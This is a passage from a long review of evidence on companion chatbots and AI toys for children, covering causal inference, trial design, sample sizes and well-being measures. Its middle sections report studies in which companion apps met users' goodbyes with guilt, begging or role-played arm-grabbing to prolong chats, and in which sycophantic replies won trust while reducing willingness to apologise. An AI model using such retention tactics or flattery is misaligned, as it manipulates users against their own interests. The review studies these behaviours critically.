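| Companionship | −0.02 | −0.05 |
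| Sharing personal matters | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that lower in-person contact "mainly" explained the links, but in their own figures it accounts for between a quarter and a third of each total. They probably wrote "mainly" because the remaining links were not statistically significant, but a link can miss significance and still be larger than one that reaches it.

### Why the mediation result does not prove a cause

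Zhang and colleagues first asked about in-person contact in the second survey, when they also measured later chatbot use and well-being. Although the surveys were a year apart, the most important part of the study relies on measurements from the same survey, which cannot show which came first.

In displacement, chatting with characters takes up evenings that people would have spent with friends, and they become unhappier as a result. But someone might instead move to a new town, lose touch with her friends, become unhappier because of it, and fill her empty evenings with a chatbot. In both cases, heavy chatbot use goes with less human contact, and less human contact goes with lower well-being. The multiplication above would give −0.025 for both, even though taking away the chatbot would help only in the first. Low mood could also come first, if people who feel bad stop going out and stay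 in with their phones.

The second link is stronger than it might otherwise be because the well-being questionnaire partly measures social contact again. Three of its six items are about loneliness, belonging and support from other people, and a person who sees nobody all week will score badly on these almost by definition.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the timing of their measurements mattered by simulating chatbot use at points between the two surveys. The link between use and well-being stayed negative, but it weakened as the simulated use moved closer to the first survey. We would expect this if chatbot use and mood rise and fall together from month to month. If chatbots caused slow, lasting harm, earlier use should have been more clearly linked to lower well-being.

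63% of the original participants did not answer the second survey, many because they had left the website that recruited them. The most intense users and the people with the highest well-being were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this, but they acknowledge that adjusting can't remove bias from things they did not measure.

Displacement could still be happening. The result is what we would see if it were, and the study is one of the few to follow companion chatbot users for as long as a year. To test displacement better, researchers could ask about human contact in three or more surveys and check whether a rise in chatbot use comes before a fall in contact.

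### Four weeks of assigned chatting

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to have conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any topic the person liked. Because of the random assignment, at least some differences between people would not depend on who chose to chat.

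The engaging voice raised engagement by about 40%. People assigned to it chatted for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those assigned to text. But the revised paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

Whatever their assigned condition, people who chose to chat for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable than lighter users. The analysis adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, so initial loneliness alone doesn't explain the difference. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week would have become lonelier and might also have started chatting more. The researchers assigned the voice and the topics, while participants chose how long to chat beyond five minutes. Like a survey, the comparison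 between heavy and light users therefore can't show whether longer chats caused the worse outcomes.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, was more favorable to voice. It reported that voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time chatting. That comparison is risky because the voice itself changed how long people chatted. Six minutes a day was ordinary for someone using the engaging voice but well above average for someone typing, so matching users by minutes compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users. If keen users are lonelier for other reasons, voice will look better than it is. It is safer to compare the whole groups as the researchers assigned them.

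Loneliness fell slightly over the month across the whole sample, and so did time with other people. Every participant had a chatbot, so neither change can be attributed to the chatbot. The researchers point out that holidays and the seasons could have caused both.

Fang and colleagues' trial is also a weak test of very heavy use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. In the Character.AI study's first survey, the average answer about daily chatting fell between "10-30 minutes" and "31-60 minutes". The trial would have missed a harm that appears only with more than an hour of daily use.

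### Chatbots that made people less lonely

The best case for companion chatbots comes from experiments that measured loneliness before and after a conversation. De Freitas, who led several of these experiments, reports in a review that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube videos or writing in a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. Over a week of daily use, each session brought relief, but the effect did not build up from day to day.

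De Freitas also describes a six-week study of college students in which some had a companion app focused on wellness and others had no app. Those with the app became less lonely, felt more connected to their university and had better well-being. Fang and colleagues' trial lacked this kind of comparison. The result suggests that a companion app can increase human connection, but it is weaker evidence about the popular apps, because an app full of romantic characters may be very different from one designed for students' wellness.

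In another trial, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion. The human pairs had briefly met in person first, which may have given them an advantage. Even so, a chatbot may help someone who would otherwise have watched videos alone but leave someone who would otherwise have texted a classmate worse off.

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) mapped 58 sources, including studies and policy documents. The strongest evidence was for short-term symptom relief from therapeutic chatbots, which deliver a structured treatment. Evidence that open-ended companions reduce loneliness in the long term was still emerging.

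Short-term relief can easily exist alongside lonelier heavy users. People who take a lot of painkillers are in more pain than average, even though painkillers work. If a chatbot takes the edge off loneliness for an evening and the loneliness returns the next day, the loneliest people will have the most reason to keep coming back. (Taking painkillers too often can also cause headaches, and it is possible that chatbots do something similar.)

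### What happens when a user says goodbye

Companion chatbots sometimes keep people in a conversation longer with replies that make it harder to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps by having a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times per app and classified the replies.

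| App | Goodbyes that drew a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The replies included guilt, hints of something the user would miss and role-played restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm. The average rate of these tactics was 37.4% across the five apps other than Flourish, a wellness app. Flourish scored zero, which shows that a companion can say goodbye without them.

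The audit can't show that anyone at these companies planned the replies. Language models learn from fiction, in which characters often beg each other to stay, and a reply in which a character grabs someone's wrist seems more likely to come from romance novels than from a plan to retain users. But optimising a chatbot for the minutes people spend on it would still favour such replies.

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

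| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Wants to say one more thing | 98 | 3.6 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Surprised that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 | 0.9 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the polite goodbye, but not because they liked it. In a second experiment, people who got the "one more thing" line were much more curious than people who got a neutral goodbye (68 compared with 51 on a 100-point scale), but both groups expected to enjoy continuing about equally, at around 57. The researchers also read 250 of the continued conversations from the first experiment. In three-quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they answered politely,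 as if not wanting to hurt Jessie's feelings.

An extra 82 seconds is not much of a harm in itself. People spend some of that time waiting to hear what the "one more thing" is, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone was worse off afterwards. The experiment is more useful for showing that time spent can rise sixfold with no rise in enjoyment.

When 1,137 other adults read one of these exchanges, those who saw the begging or the arm-grabbing were much more willing to stop using the app. But the "one more thing" line, which had kept people longest, made readers no more willing to quit than a neutral goodbye did. A company that tracked both minutes of use and cancellations would therefore tend to drop the crude tactics and keep the one that keeps users longest.

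De Freitas and colleagues tested only adults. Children often treat toys as having feelings, so a child who hears that her toy will be lonely without her may well find it harder to walk away. But a five-year-old who gets distracted may leave without saying goodbye.

### Flattery after a quarrel

A chatbot can also win approval by telling people they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reported two experiments as a preprint in 2025 and three, with 2,405 participants in total, when it appeared in Science in March 2026. In each experiment, people received either flattering or non-flattering replies about a quarrel, then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising.

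| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like wording | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own past quarrel, live chat with an AI | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The last experiment is the most realistic and has the smallest effect, a 10% fall, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. People presumably hold firmer views on their own quarrels than on ones they have just read about.

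The percentages also compare flattery with an AI that pushed back more, because every group received advice. If the less flattering AI persuaded some people to apologise, part of the gap would be due to that rather than to harm from flattery. The experiments also did not measure whether anyone later apologised, only what people intended to do.

Even so, people trusted the flattering AI more and rated its replies about 9% higher in quality.

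*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that flattery had much the same effect in these experiments whether the wording was warm or machine-like, and whether people believed the reply came from an AI or a person. Reminding a child that a toy is only a computer may therefore protect the child less than parents hope.

The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or how that person might see it, which the preprint suggests is a reason for the effect. Children need practice at considering the other person's view, and they get plenty of it from friends who argue back. A chatbot could provide some too. Lilo, the simulated group chat in which children practised handling a quarrel, at least included the other side of the argument.

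### Character.AI and its younger users

Use of a chatbot can grow faster than the evidence about its effects, as it has with Character.AI. De Freitas puts its active users at 28 million. Fang and colleagues cite reports that Character.AI handled 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume, and that people spent about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT.

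Families have sued the company over the deaths of minors who used its chatbots, alleging that the chatbots contributed to the deaths. The research above can neither confirm nor refute these allegations, because Zhang and colleagues surveyed only adults, and the audit of goodbyes examined the chatbots' replies, not the people who received them. An average effect on well-being would also reveal little about rare deaths, since a service could slightly help most of its users and still do terrible harm to a few.

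In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats with its characters. The company, which investors once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported. In early December, according to Character.AI's announcement, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says the service will keep running and the buyer will not get under-18s' accounts or data. The bankruptcy suggests that hours of use were a poor guide even to the business's value. It is not evidence that the chatbots harmed anyone, because companies fail for many reasons.

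The 2025 restriction took a popular chatbot away from many teenagers at about the same time. If researchers had asked those teenagers about their friends, sleep and mood before it and again a few months later, they could have learned more about young users than the adult studies can show. Some teenagers would have moved to another chatbot, so the researchers would also have had to ask which ones they were using.

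## What study designs can show whether a product helps?

To show that a product helps children, researchers need to decide at random which families get it, then test the children without the product. Few studies of children's AI products do both. After the Qrobot trial, Meng and colleagues proposed three practices that would bring more studies closer to this design.

One way to test whether a product helps is to remove it for a while, or interrupt its use, and check which benefits remain. If a talking toy fox has taught a child to ask questions back, she should still ask them when the toy is put away. Researchers who claim that a robot teaches social skills should also register their main outcome before the trial begins, and it should be a test of those skills with people.

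A study can also measure whether the product displaces contact with other people, alongside measuring engagement. It can record how often the child approaches other people, how often a parent joins in, and how the child divides time between people and devices.

They also want researchers to report emotional relief and transfer separately. In the Qrobot trial, the improvement in guardian-rated anxiety and the loss of empathy were almost the same size, so averaging them into a single well-being score would have made the robot appear to have no effect.

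### Measuring what usage figures leave out

Coded play sessions are the most direct way to count how often a child approaches people. A researcher films the child and a parent playing with ordinary toys for ten minutes, and a coder marks each time the child speaks to the parent, shows them something or asks for help. Venker and Johnson used a similar method to compare noisy toys with quiet ones. One assistant transcribed each session, another reviewed it, and they settled disagreements together. A separate pair then transcribed 16 of the 56 sessions from scratch, and the two versions differed by only two or three of the child's utterances on average.

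Those coders could hear which toys were making noise, so they knew which condition they were coding. A study of an AI toy can avoid this by leaving the toy out of the filmed session. Families have little to do, but parents have to trust the researchers with video of their child, and the researchers spend many hours transcribing it. The main source of error is that the ten filmed minutes may not be typical, because a parent who knows the camera is running may put more effort into playing than usual.

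Displacement happens over whole days, so it needs other methods.

| Method | Burden on the family | Privacy cost | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening diary | A few minutes a day for a parent | Low | Parents forget, or tidy up the day |
| Prompts through the day | A parent answers a short question on the phone several times a day | Moderate | Parents miss prompts when they are busy |
| Device logs | Almost none | Moderate, or high if they include speech | Minutes of use don't reveal what the child gave up |
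| Worn recorder | The child wears a special vest | High, because it records everyone nearby | Software may mistake the toy for a person |

Prompts give precise estimates for groups of children but not for individual children. Suppose a child spends 10% of her day with a toy, and a parent answers five prompts a day for a week. With 35 answers, the estimate for that child has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. For the average of 63 children, the margin is a little over 1 point, if the answers are independent.

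The most common recorder is LENA. According to *Fostering Infant/Toddler Mental Health and Language in Underserved Family Child Care Settings*, it records everything within hearing for up to 16 hours, and its software estimates the number of adult words and conversational turns and the amount of electronic noise. *From data to discovery* describes how the software sorts speech into men, women, the child wearing the recorder and other children, with separate categories for noise, television and silence. None of these categories fits a toy that talks like a person. If the software counts the toy as an adult, it could report a lot of conversation in a home where the parents have gone quiet. Researchers could check for this by running the toy near the recorder in an empty room, and could use the toy's log to cut out the minutes when it was talking.

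A Danish trial shows how much disruption families will accept. *Screen Media Use and Mental Health of Children and Adolescents* (Schmidt-Persson, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2024) describes 89 families, about half of whom handed over their phones and tablets for two weeks and cut other leisure screen time to three hours a week. The researchers checked this with tracking apps, computer software and television monitors. Of 86 children in the families that cut back, 83 stayed within the seven hours a week that counted as compliance.

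The children also wore motion sensors, which showed that they gained 45 minutes a day of active leisure time compared with the other children. This gain is a measure of how much active time screens had displaced. But a motion sensor can't distinguish a child playing with her brother from one pacing out of boredom. The method also demands a lot of participants. The trial's protocol, *Short-term efficacy of reducing screen media use on physical activity*, had people wear two sensors around the clock for a week, both before and after.

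Counting turns between parent and child is a better measure of whether parents join in than time in the same room, because a parent on the sofa may be reading email. The reading-robot study counted turns, and its dataset, *Data from: Social robots as conversational catalysts*, lists the parent's and the child's talking time separately, so researchers could check whether the parent did all the talking. Scassellati and colleagues used cameras in the home to track which way the child and caregiver were facing, and collected 127 hours of data. This method intrudes heavily on privacy and can't separate joining in from watching the same screen. Asking parents to tick a box after each session is cheaper, but they may overstate how often they took part.

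### A transfer test with a made-up word

To show that a child has learned a skill from a product, a study has to test the child without it. A small example is *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021), in which 22 children aged 5 to 10 chatted with a tablet character whose lines came from a hidden researcher. The character told each child that it sometimes spoke too slowly and that saying "bungo" would speed it up. Other speakers then slowed down in the same way, without mentioning the word.

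| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| A different character on the tablet | 77% |
| Parent, in the lab | 68% |
| Parent, at home | 55% |
| Unfamiliar researcher | 18% |

The study did not need a control group because children don't hear "bungo" in ordinary life, so they must have learned it from the character. A test of vocabulary or sharing would need one, because children also learn those elsewhere.

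The result also depended heavily on who did the testing. The habit carried over to a parent but mostly not to a stranger, so using only one of them as the tester would have skewed the researchers' conclusion about whether it carries over to people. The children may have thought it rude to say "bungo" to an adult they had just met. A child who doesn't use a skill in a test may still have it, so it makes sense to test with at least one familiar person and one stranger.

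The lab visit took about 46 minutes, which is a light burden. The home test was less reliable because it depended on parents to run it and report what happened. Even in the lab, three parents did not slow down as planned.

### Which comparison answers which question?

| Comparison | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Product or usual activity | Is the child better off with the product than without it? | Families know who got it, and any new toy is exciting |
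| Product or a good non-AI alternative | Is the product a better choice than a book, a game or a therapist? | Equal results may mean that both work or that neither does |
| Keep the product or put it away | What changes when current users lose it? | The effect of having the product gets mixed up with the effect of losing it |
| Both options for each child, in random order (crossover) | Which option works better for the same child at the time? | The first option can affect results during the second |

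Comparing the product with usual activity comes closest to measuring benefit as Y₁ − Y₀. Parents deciding whether to buy a toy need this comparison. A clinic that already offers therapy needs to know how the product compares with that therapy, which is why David and colleagues compared their robot with conventional treatment. A trial with three groups can answer both questions, but it needs about 50% more children than a trial with two.

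A crossover needs far fewer children, because each child is compared with herself. If a child's scores under the two options correlate at 0.6, a crossover can detect a half-standard-deviation difference with about 26 children, while a trial with two separate groups needs 126. But a crossover only suits effects that appear quickly and then go away. *Experimental designs for small randomised clinical trials* (Cornu, Kassai and colleagues, 2013) reviews 12 designs and warns against crossovers when learning can affect the outcome. A crossover suits measuring how much a child talks during ten minutes with a noisy toy, but not how many words she knows, because she can't unlearn words before the second half. This carryover also occurs when whole classes swap, and *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for such studies, calls it a key limitation.

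Withdrawal trials have a selection problem. In medicine, they often start by giving everyone the drug, and only patients who respond to it enter the randomised stage. Cornu and colleagues point out that this overestimates the drug's effect. Lehert (2026), in *Methodological considerations for analyzing enriched enrolment randomized withdrawal trials*, analysed 36 such trials and found that, on average, only about 62% of patients reached the randomised stage. A toy trial that recruits current owners unintentionally makes a similar selection, because families who disliked the toy have already returned it or given it away. Its results apply to children who liked the toy.

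### Why withdrawal alone can't show that owning a product was harmful

Take Otto, an invented talking otter that its maker advertises as helping five- and six-year-olds to tell stories. Each child tells a story to an adult, with Otto out of the room, and gets a score from 0 to 20. Here are four situations that a trial might run into:

| What is really going on | Kept Otto | Otto put away | Never had Otto |
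|---|---|---|---|
| Otto was holding children back | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Parents made a fuss of children who lost Otto | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| Otto taught a lasting skill | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Otto did nothing | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A withdrawal trial includes only children who have owned Otto. If children whose Otto was put away scored 2 points higher than those who kept it, Otto might have been holding children back, or parents might have compensated for the loss. If the two groups scored the same, Otto might have taught a lasting skill or nothing at all, so an effective toy could look useless.

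Comparison with children who never had Otto can distinguish these cases, but all the children must be randomly assigned to their groups from the same pool, because families who chose not to buy a talking otter probably differ from those who did.

The Danish screen trial has the same limit. Parents whose families gave up their devices for two weeks rated their children's difficulties 1.67 points lower on a 40-point scale (d = 0.53) than the other parents did. This is evidence that a two-week break helps, although the parents doing the rating knew their families were taking one. It doesn't show that the children would have been better off if they had never owned a tablet.

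### A plan for testing Otto

Suppose a research team tests the maker's claim by recruiting 150 families who don't own Otto, with one child from each. After a first round of tests, a computer assigns 75 families to borrow Otto and 75 to carry on as usual. The second group gets Otto when the study ends. Cornu and colleagues call this a delayed start, and it makes the wait easier to accept.

Before the first family joins, the team publicly registers one primary outcome, the child's story score at week 12. For this test, an adult the child hasn't met hands over a picture book without words, and the child tells the story while Otto stays at home. Choosing the outcome in advance matters because the team will also measure bedtime talk, worry, vocabulary and several other things. If the toy has no effect and the team tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least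 one statistically significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The scorers don't know who had Otto. They read typed transcripts from which an assistant has deleted any mention of otters. The parents can't be kept from knowing, so the team treats their ratings as secondary.

To check whether the product displaces conversation with parents, the team has each child wear a recorder on two ordinary days before the trial and two near week 12, then compares the conversational turns between child and parent. Parents also keep a short diary during those weeks. The team reports bedtime worry separately, because a combined average could hide that a child became calmer but their stories got worse.

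Otto's log records minutes of use, dates and software versions. The team uses it to check whether families used the toy, but keeps every child in the group the computer assigned them to. If the team dropped the families who didn't use Otto, it would be comparing keen families with everybody else.

At week 12, the computer picks half of the Otto families to put the toy away for four weeks. At week 16, everyone takes the story test again with a new book. The team then has all three groups in the table above.

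The removal also needs a stopping rule for distress. Meng and colleagues asked guardians to watch for lasting sleep problems, long periods of being upset and a marked decline in everyday functioning. For Otto, the team could return the toy the same day if a child has three bad nights in a row, or whenever a parent or child wants it back. If more than four of the first 20 families need this, an independent panel would pause the removals. These thresholds are judgement calls, but the team has to set them before it sees any results.

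Children who get Otto back still count in the removal group. If one in eight gets it back, and those children end up like the ones who kept Otto, the measured gap between the groups shrinks by an eighth. Being able to give Otto back is worth that small reduction.

### How many children does the trial need?

The 75 families per group come from a standard formula. Let d be the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The team accepts a 5% risk of a significant result when the toy does nothing, and wants an 80% chance (the trial's power) of a significant result when the effect really is d. The number of children in each group, or arm, is then

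n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If story scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and the team wants to be able to detect a gain of 2 points, d is 0.5 and n is 15.7/0.25, or 63 children.

| Effect size d | Children per arm |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.3 | 175 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.9 | 20 |

These numbers don't allow for dropout. The Danish trial was missing follow-up questionnaires for about one child in ten after only two weeks. If the Otto team expects to lose 15% over 12 weeks, it needs 63/0.85, which rounds up to 75 per arm.

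With 20 children per arm, as in the Qrobot trial, the smallest effect a trial can reliably detect is √(15.7/20), or about 0.9. If the true effect were 0.5, a trial of that size would detect it only about one time in three. The Otto team has the same problem in its removal stage. After dropout, about 32 children will have kept Otto and 32 will have put it away, which is enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 or larger. The removal stage therefore can't provide the main result.

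An effect of 0.5 may also be too optimistic. Taking away nearly all leisure screens produced an effect of 0.53 on parents' ratings, and one toy seems likely to matter less to a child's general well-being. For storytelling, 0.5 is more reasonable, because Otto gives children practice in the skill the test measures. If the team wanted bedtime worry as its primary outcome, it should probably plan for an effect of 0.3, which requires 175 children per arm.

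Testing children at the start can reduce the number needed. If starting and final scores correlate at r, adjusting for the starting score multiplies the required number by 1 − r². With r = 0.6, the requirement falls from 63 children to 41. For an effect of 0.5, Lehert calculates that adjusting for starting scores reduces the requirement to 50 per group, and that also adjusting for two facts about the period before randomisation reduces it to 26. But he used the average results of 36 drug trials, and individual children may be much less predictable than averages. It would be safer to recruit the full 75 and use the adjustment only to make the estimate more precise.

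The formula also assumes that children don't affect one another. In a nursery, they would play with each other's otters, so researchers would have to assign whole classes and recruit more children. *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health*, a trial protocol, describes a similar plan to assign 80 groups of two to six friends, aged 13 to 24, either to cut their screen time together for four weeks or to carry on as usual.

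### Are trials too slow for products that keep changing?

Trials can be very slow. In the Danish trial, each family gave up its devices for two weeks, but enrolment and follow-up ran from June 2019 to March 2021, and the mental health results appeared in July 2024. A toy company could replace its language model several times in those five years.

Most of that time, though, went on finding families, analysing the data and publishing, and very little went on waiting for children to change. A company with thousands of customers could recruit much faster, for example by offering trial places to families on a waiting list for a new toy. The Otto plan takes 16 weeks once a family has joined.

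The team can also test in stages and run the long trial only on versions that pass the quick tests. The first stage could be a website. Xiao and colleagues built ToyTalk as one before anyone put it inside a toy, partly to keep more control over safety and speech recognition. The second stage could be a crossover study in a lab, where around 26 children and their parents would play with two versions of Otto, one that waits three seconds for an answer and one that waits one second. The team would count the turns between parent and child. This could take a few weeks, and the team could drop any version that stops parents from talking before starting a 16-week trial.

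Testing features also gives results that stay useful for longer. Dangol and colleagues call for research on how specific features, such as a toy's voice and responsiveness, shape children's play. A finding that children talk more when a toy waits longer could still apply after the maker changes the language model, but a finding that "Otto 2.1 works" might not.

Adaptive trials change as results come in. In the "play the winner" design that Cornu and colleagues describe, the team imagines an urn with one ball for each version of the toy. It draws a ball to decide which version the next child gets, and puts the ball back. The team then adds a ball for that version if the child does well, or for the other version if not. Over time, more children get the better version. This requires a quick yes-or-no result, such as whether the toy stopped when the child told it to. It doesn't work for vocabulary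 gains, because the next 50 children would have joined before the first one's results arrived. It can also leave very few children in the group with the worse version, which makes the comparison less precise. No trial of a child's AI toy seems to have used this design.

A stepped wedge design would suit a company that plans to release its product everywhere anyway. For example, ten nurseries could all get Otto in random order, with two more starting each month. Researchers would compare the nurseries that have Otto with those still waiting. The company would give up almost nothing except the choice of which nurseries start first.

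None of this fully answers the objection, because a trial's result applies to the version the children used, and a large update can make it out of date. Researchers can ask the maker to make only safety fixes during the trial, and can repeat the short tests after each big change. If those results change a lot, the product needs a new home trial.

### Is it fair to take a toy away?

Children get attached to these products. Zhao and McEwen (2025), in *The robot that stayed*, revisited 19 families who had hosted a reading robot for preschoolers four years earlier. The children were now 7 to 10 and had outgrown its lessons, but 18 of the families still had it. Some kept it charged or used it to play music, and families described it as something like a member of the household. The study doesn't show that removing the robot would have harmed anyone, but researchers shouldn't assume that a child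 won't mind losing one.

In *Beyond Usability*, Meng and colleagues explain that they limited earlier use of the Qrobot to three months, partly to reduce the risk of taking it from a child who had come to depend on it. They also warned guardians that the child might ask for the robot and advised them on how to respond. Children could stop at any point. These safeguards were sensible, and guardians reported no lasting distress. But because of the limit, we can't learn from the trial how children react after a year or two of use, when removal might be hardest and displacement might be greatest.

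The Danish researchers left out any child who showed signs of not wanting to take part. They also had at least one parent give up a phone, which probably made the two weeks feel less like a punishment.

For a new product, a delayed start avoids most of the problem, because the children in the comparison group wait for a toy but never have one taken away. When a toy does have to be returned, it helps if parents explain on the first day that Otto is on loan until Easter, like a library book, so the child has 12 weeks to get used to the idea. For children who already own a toy, researchers could begin with a break of a few days and extend it only if the child is coping. They should be most careful with autistic children, who may rely heavily on routine.

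Some children may still be upset. A child who can't fall asleep without Otto would appear in a usage log as one of the toy's most engaged users. Her parents would probably want to know that she depends on Otto before the toy breaks or the company switches off its servers, because nobody could then give it back the same day.

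## Which well-being measures could replace time and satisfaction scores?

No well-being measure can yet replace time and satisfaction scores for children of every age. From about age seven, children can answer tested questionnaires on whether they feel free, capable and close to other people, and researchers could use these in a trial like the one planned for Otto. For younger children, who are the intended users of many talking toys, observing behavior is still better than using questionnaires. UNICEF's framework helps people decide what to measure, but it doesn't provide ways to measure it.

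### UNICEF's eight outcomes

The RITEC-8 framework lists eight ways digital play can be good for a child. RITEC stands for Responsible Innovation in Technology for Children, a project that UNICEF and the LEGO Group founded and the LEGO Foundation funds. The table compares the current outcomes, from UNICEF Innocenti's *Responsible Innovation in Technology for Children*, with their nearest equivalents in the first version, from UNICEF Innocenti's 2022 publication of the same title.

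| Outcome now | Nearest in 2022 | What the child should get |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Empowerment | Free choice of how to play |
| Competence | Competence | A sense of being able and improving |
| Emotions | Emotional regulation | Practice at feeling, recognising and managing emotions |
| Relationships | Social connection | Connection with others and a sense of belonging |
| Creativity | Creativity | Chances to imagine, build and experiment |
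| Identities | Self-actualisation | Chances to explore and express who they are |
| Safety and security | Safety and security | Being safe and feeling safe |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | Diversity, equity and inclusion | Play that represents them and that they can take part in |

In the first phase, researchers held workshops on well-being and digital play with over 300 children aged 7 to 18 in 13 countries. They also examined survey data from 34,000 children in 30 countries. The children cared most about loving others and being loved by family and friends, and many said that games were more fun with friends.

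The second phase added studies of children playing. UNICEF's *RITEC Design Toolbox* says that research with 787 children, mainly aged 8 to 12, in 18 countries "defined and validated" the framework. That total covers both phases, and the three second-phase studies, which tested the framework, included 374 children.

The 2022 definition of emotional regulation included "flow", a state of full involvement and enjoyment, so a game could have counted as supporting well-being simply by absorbing the child. The current definition leaves flow out, which seems right because a child can be just as absorbed in a game that doesn't benefit her.

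### What the second phase tested

In the largest study, children aged 8 to 12 in after-school programmes in the US, Chile and South Africa received tablets with six commercial games. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Can Digital Games Enhance Children's Well-being?*, written by members of the research team, reports that the programme lasted ten weeks and that a control group from the same schools did their usual activities, such as basketball. Both groups answered established well-being questionnaires before and after the ten weeks.

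Overall well-being rose significantly in the South African games group. In the US and Chile, the team reports gains only among children who had particular needs at the start. For example, children who felt lonely and excluded beforehand felt more connected to others afterward.

Children with very low scores tend to move back towards the average anyway, so some of a gain like this may have nothing to do with the game. If scores before and after correlate at 0.6, children who start 1.5 standard deviations below average will end up about 0.9 below it, a gain of 0.6 that no game caused. The fair comparison is with equally lonely children who played basketball. The team presents its findings as comparisons between the two groups, which would solve this problem if it compared equally lonely children. But the lonely children are only part of each country's sample, so the estimate for them is probably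 imprecise.

The funding also matters because two of the six games were LEGO games. Still, the researchers did not report a general benefit in all three countries. UNICEF's research director says in LEGO Group's *Digital games can have a positive impact on children’s well-being* (2024) that not all children or games show a positive effect.

The other two studies looked at how play affects different children. *'I just go headbutt a tree or something'* (Scott, Chesworth and colleagues, 2025) followed 50 children aged 6 to 12 at home in four countries. It found 11 "drivers" of play, such as wanting to collect things, be in control or be with other people, and argues that a feature which helps one child may not help another. In an Australian laboratory, researchers recorded the heart rates, eye movements and facial expressions of 69 children during play, then asked the children to help interpret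 the recordings. Asking the children is a good way to make sense of sensor data, because a racing heart can mean delight or fear.

According to the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *New Research from UNICEF Innocenti Tests the RITEC Framework with Kids*, the framework "mostly" held up. The studies show that games can support several of the framework's outcomes for some children, but it is less clear that they tested the framework as a whole. A rise in well-being after ten weeks of Angry Birds doesn't show that there are eight outcomes rather than five, or that creativity and identities are separate outcomes. The researchers also left multiplayer games out of the tablet study and paid less attention to safety. The children played games, so applying the results to a toy that claims to be their friend is a guess, though a reasonable one.

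### Three questions about Gabbo

RITEC-8 is a list of aims, so an evaluator has to turn each one into something two observers would score the same way. Here are three possible questions for Gabbo, the soft toy in the Cambridge and Washington studies.

| Outcome | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Does the toy stop or change the subject when the child tells it to? | Share of requests that work the first time |
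| Creativity | When the child starts pretending, does the toy's next reply keep the game going? | Share of pretend offers that the toy accepts |
| Relationships | Do the child and parent talk to each other as much as when the toy is off? | Turns between them per minute, with the toy on and off |

Gabbo would have lost points on all three measures. When one child said "go to bed", an adult had to switch the toy off for him. Gabbo also refused an imaginary present and sometimes mistook a parent for the child. A toy that stops for two of a child's eight requests to stop has an autonomy score of 25%.

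The first two scores measure the toy's behaviour. A toy could get full marks on both and leave the child no more creative or independent than before, so these scores are best for finding faults early. The third compares what the family does with and without the toy, which is closer to measuring benefit.

Emotions are harder to score. University of Cambridge's *New report calls for AI toy safety standards* describes a child who told the toy "I love you". The toy replied, "please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". Anyone would mark that as a bad reply. But even with the outcome defined, observers could easily disagree about "I love you too", which is kinder and may also make the child more attached to a machine.

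The outcomes can also conflict. A UNICEF poster quotes a child who likes turning off a game's multiplayer mode so that "Mummy and Yara can't join me". This is good for the child's autonomy but seems bad for relationships. According to the poster, the outcomes are not a checklist, and no game can serve them all for every child. Designers may focus on one or a few, as long as the game is safe and does not harm the others.

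### Autonomy, competence and relatedness

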